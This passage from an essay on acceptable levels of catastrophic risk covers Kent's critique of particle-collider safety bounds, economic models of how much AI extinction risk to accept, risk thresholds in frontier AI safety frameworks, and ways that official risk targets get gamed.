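The safeguards are also harder to treat as independent. A terrorist will look for a way past all of them, and a great war could disable most of them at once. Most importantly, aircraft became safer because investigators learned from each crash and changed the next design, and nobody could do this after human extinction.

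### Setting the limit before the estimate

The most careful discussion of an acceptable risk of destroying the world came out of the dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The physicists' limit of 2 in a billion a year comes to 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years of operation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the six billion people then alive:

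0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

The physicists had called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound", but it allowed for an expected loss of 120 lives. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people.

They also claimed that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. A second group of physicists had a range of results, and at first said that one of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. Their most cautious figure then became about 1 in 100,000, which allows for 60,000 expected deaths.

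A bound is the highest risk that the evidence allows, so Kent wasn't saying that the collider would kill 120 people. The calculations were also consistent with a risk of zero, which he thought was probably the truth. Both groups also had theoretical arguments for safety, which he left aside. His test for a bound is whether we'd still go ahead if we knew the risk was that high. If we wouldn't, the bound alone isn't enough to reassure us.

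The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends the calculation by arguing that people making decisions for society usually avoid gambles with very large losses, so a small chance of killing everyone should seem at least as bad to them as the certain death of the expected number of people. This is a value judgement, but a common one in safety policy, and the physicists didn't offer another way to decide that 2 in 100 million was low enough.

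A limit on risk may not be a real check if the same person also supplies the estimate. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicists' report gave good reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

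Anyone who wants an experiment to go ahead can look at the risk estimate and then set the acceptable limit slightly above it. Kent therefore wanted people to agree on acceptable limits in advance, and wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help examine its risks long before it began.

He also worked out a limit. British rules for nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. That is five expected deaths per million years. To be equally strict about an accident that would kill six billion people, we'd need a yearly probability of

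0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶,

which Kent rounds to one in a million billion. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years makes the limit ten million times stricter.

His reasoning resembles some existing rules. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects safety limits from many industries, describes American dam guidelines based on how many people a failure would kill. Where a guideline keeps the expected deaths per year constant, the acceptable probability of a failure is ten times lower if it would kill ten times as many people.

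One objection Kent considers is that he counts the risks of an experiment but not its benefits. He partly accepts this, since a discovery might one day save many lives, but replies that benefits could only justify taking a risk, not make it negligible. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop all progress, but Kent thinks more research before the collider opened could have lowered the bounds a great deal.

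He is less sympathetic to the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. As he points out, if an industry killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, the fact that far more die of natural causes wouldn't excuse it.

Kent's argument for setting the limit first is stronger than his argument for any particular number. No safety study could show that a risk is below one in a million billion, because the study would be far more likely than that to contain a mistake. His limit is also for a new danger that we can avoid by cancelling an experiment. Ord's constant rate of 0.18% a year is nearly two trillion times higher than Kent's limit, but we can't avoid that risk in the same way. For dangers that already exist, it's more useful to ask which measures reduce the risk most for the money.

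### How much risk from AI to accept

AI falls between these cases, because the technology exists but people can still choose whether to build more dangerous versions. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. He uses commercial flying as a comparison, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year mean a risk of roughly one in ten million per flight. He suggests this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk that AI poses to the whole species.

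It is hard to decide what in AI corresponds to a flight. Airlines operate so many flights that a limit of one accident per ten million still allows about three accidents a year, which the industry survives. If each conversation with an AI system counted as a flight, and there were a billion a day, the same limit would allow a hundred conversations a day to cause extinction. A limit for AI has to cover a period, such as a year or a century, or one particular decision.

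Growiec and Prettner calculate a limit for a single decision. They imagine a ruler who wants the best outcome for humanity and has to choose whether to build transformative AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, either everyone dies at once, with probability *p*, or consumption grows by 30% a year. Let *W*₀ be the total welfare without AI and *W*₁ the total welfare if AI goes well. The ruler should build it if (1 − *p*)*W*₁ is greater than *W*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

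*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

The answer depends mostly on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. These results assume that the ruler values welfare 3% less for each year of delay.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

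Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, based on studies of how individuals behave. This value gives 0.28%, which is below even the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by AI.

At 1.5, however, the result also depends on an assumption about how good life is now. In their model, welfare is proportional to

1/*ρ* − 1/(√*C* × (*ρ* + *g*/2)),

where *ρ* is the 3% discount, *g* is the growth rate, and *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. Their results fit a *C* of about 47,000. People who already consume 47,000 times that minimum have almost everything that consumption can give them, so they have very little to gain from AI. If I set *C* to 100 instead, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 6%. I don't know which value is right, and studies of how people invest or save wouldn't settle it.

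They also calculate how much society should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI from being built. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That percentage applies to consumption in a world that grows by 30% a year, not to what people consume now. Consumption in such a world grows eightfold in about seven years, so giving up 87.5% of it would make people rich about seven years later than otherwise.

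Safety rules for AI mostly don't use numbers like these. Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have to add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limiting the risk itself. For example, a rule might state that an AI system must not increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. That increase is a conditional estimate, the risk with the system minus the risk without it. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds.

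Progress towards numerical limits has been slow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 0% for stating fully in numbers how much risk it will tolerate. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) use networks of conditional probabilities to build better thresholds for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are probably a more promising place to start than extinction, because they happen often enough to check the estimates. *Taking control* (2023) went much further, proposing that developers of powerful AI should have to show that their systems keep the risk of extinction below an acceptable threshold.

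OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop where some participants doubted that aviation and nuclear power were good models for AI risk thresholds, because AI changes quickly, has many uses and has few past accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That's fair, but even the first reactors had pumps and valves that engineers could test separately. We don't yet know how to divide an AI system into parts whose failure rates we can multiply.

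A limit can be useful even before anyone can prove that a system meets it. AIGI (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that defining an "unacceptable" risk forces people to decide how much risk they will take. AI companies now largely make that decision themselves. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. According to CFG, a European think tank, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and companies have to show that their products are safe enough.

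### How targets go wrong

A target gives people a reason to lower the estimate instead of the risk. According to Price, NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put it at about one in 100 launches. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers were about right.

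If an estimate of extinction risk were as mistaken as the managers' estimate, no series of launches would expose the error. A minister who has promised to halve the risk could lower the estimate without making anyone safer, either by appointing more optimistic forecasters or by measuring the risk up to a fixed date, since the estimate would tend to fall as that date approached. The best protection is to have different people estimate the risk and set the target, and to keep the minister from choosing the forecasters. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, whose work *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* discusses, thought that in a democracy technical experts should work out how large a risk is, and society should decide how much to accept.

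Forecasters will sometimes have good reasons to change their method, and then they should redo their old estimates with the new one. Only the fall in estimated risk that remains should count towards the target, and the minister should be able to name the measures that produced it.

Companies can meet a target by changing what they compare themselves with. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI developers measure only how much riskier a new model is than their previous model or a competitor's. If each model is 5% more dangerous than the one before, each increase looks small, but after twenty releases the danger is about 2.7 times its original level. Comparing every model with the risk level at one fixed date would prevent this.

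Targets also encourage funders to favour work whose results can be counted. Astronomers can report precisely how many asteroids they found last year, while a researcher who works on controlling AI may have nothing comparable to report. But Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. On his figures, removing that risk completely would be worth the same as removing one part in 100,000 of the risk from AI. Before funding the measure with better data, we should ask how small a reduction in the other risk would be worth more. Even if Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times too high, removing one part in 1,000 of that lower risk would be worth as much as removing the whole risk from asteroids and comets.

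This question can be abused as well, since almost any project can claim to remove one part in 1,000 of a large danger. It's reasonable to ask the people running it for a nearer goal that someone can check, such as how many laboratories have adopted a safeguard or how often it stops a simulated attack. They should also explain why reaching that goal would lower the risk. Otherwise they may meet the goal without making extinction less likely.

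The last problem is that a precise number can seem better supported than it is. Participants at the OECD workshop warned that expressing a threshold as a number can conceal the value judgements in it. Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% depends on a particular view of risk, and other views change it to 45% or 0.001%. One passage of their paper gives the limit as 0.0028%, which is a hundred times too strict, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the probability 0.0028.

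It would be more useful to publish the estimate at which the decision changes. At $100 million per basis point, measure C is worth its cost if the hazard is above 0.4%, measure A if it is above 1%, and measure B if it is above 2%. Priya and Tom can therefore pay for C straight away. To decide about A, they only have to agree on whether the hazard is above 1%, not on a specific number between 0.5% and 16.7%.
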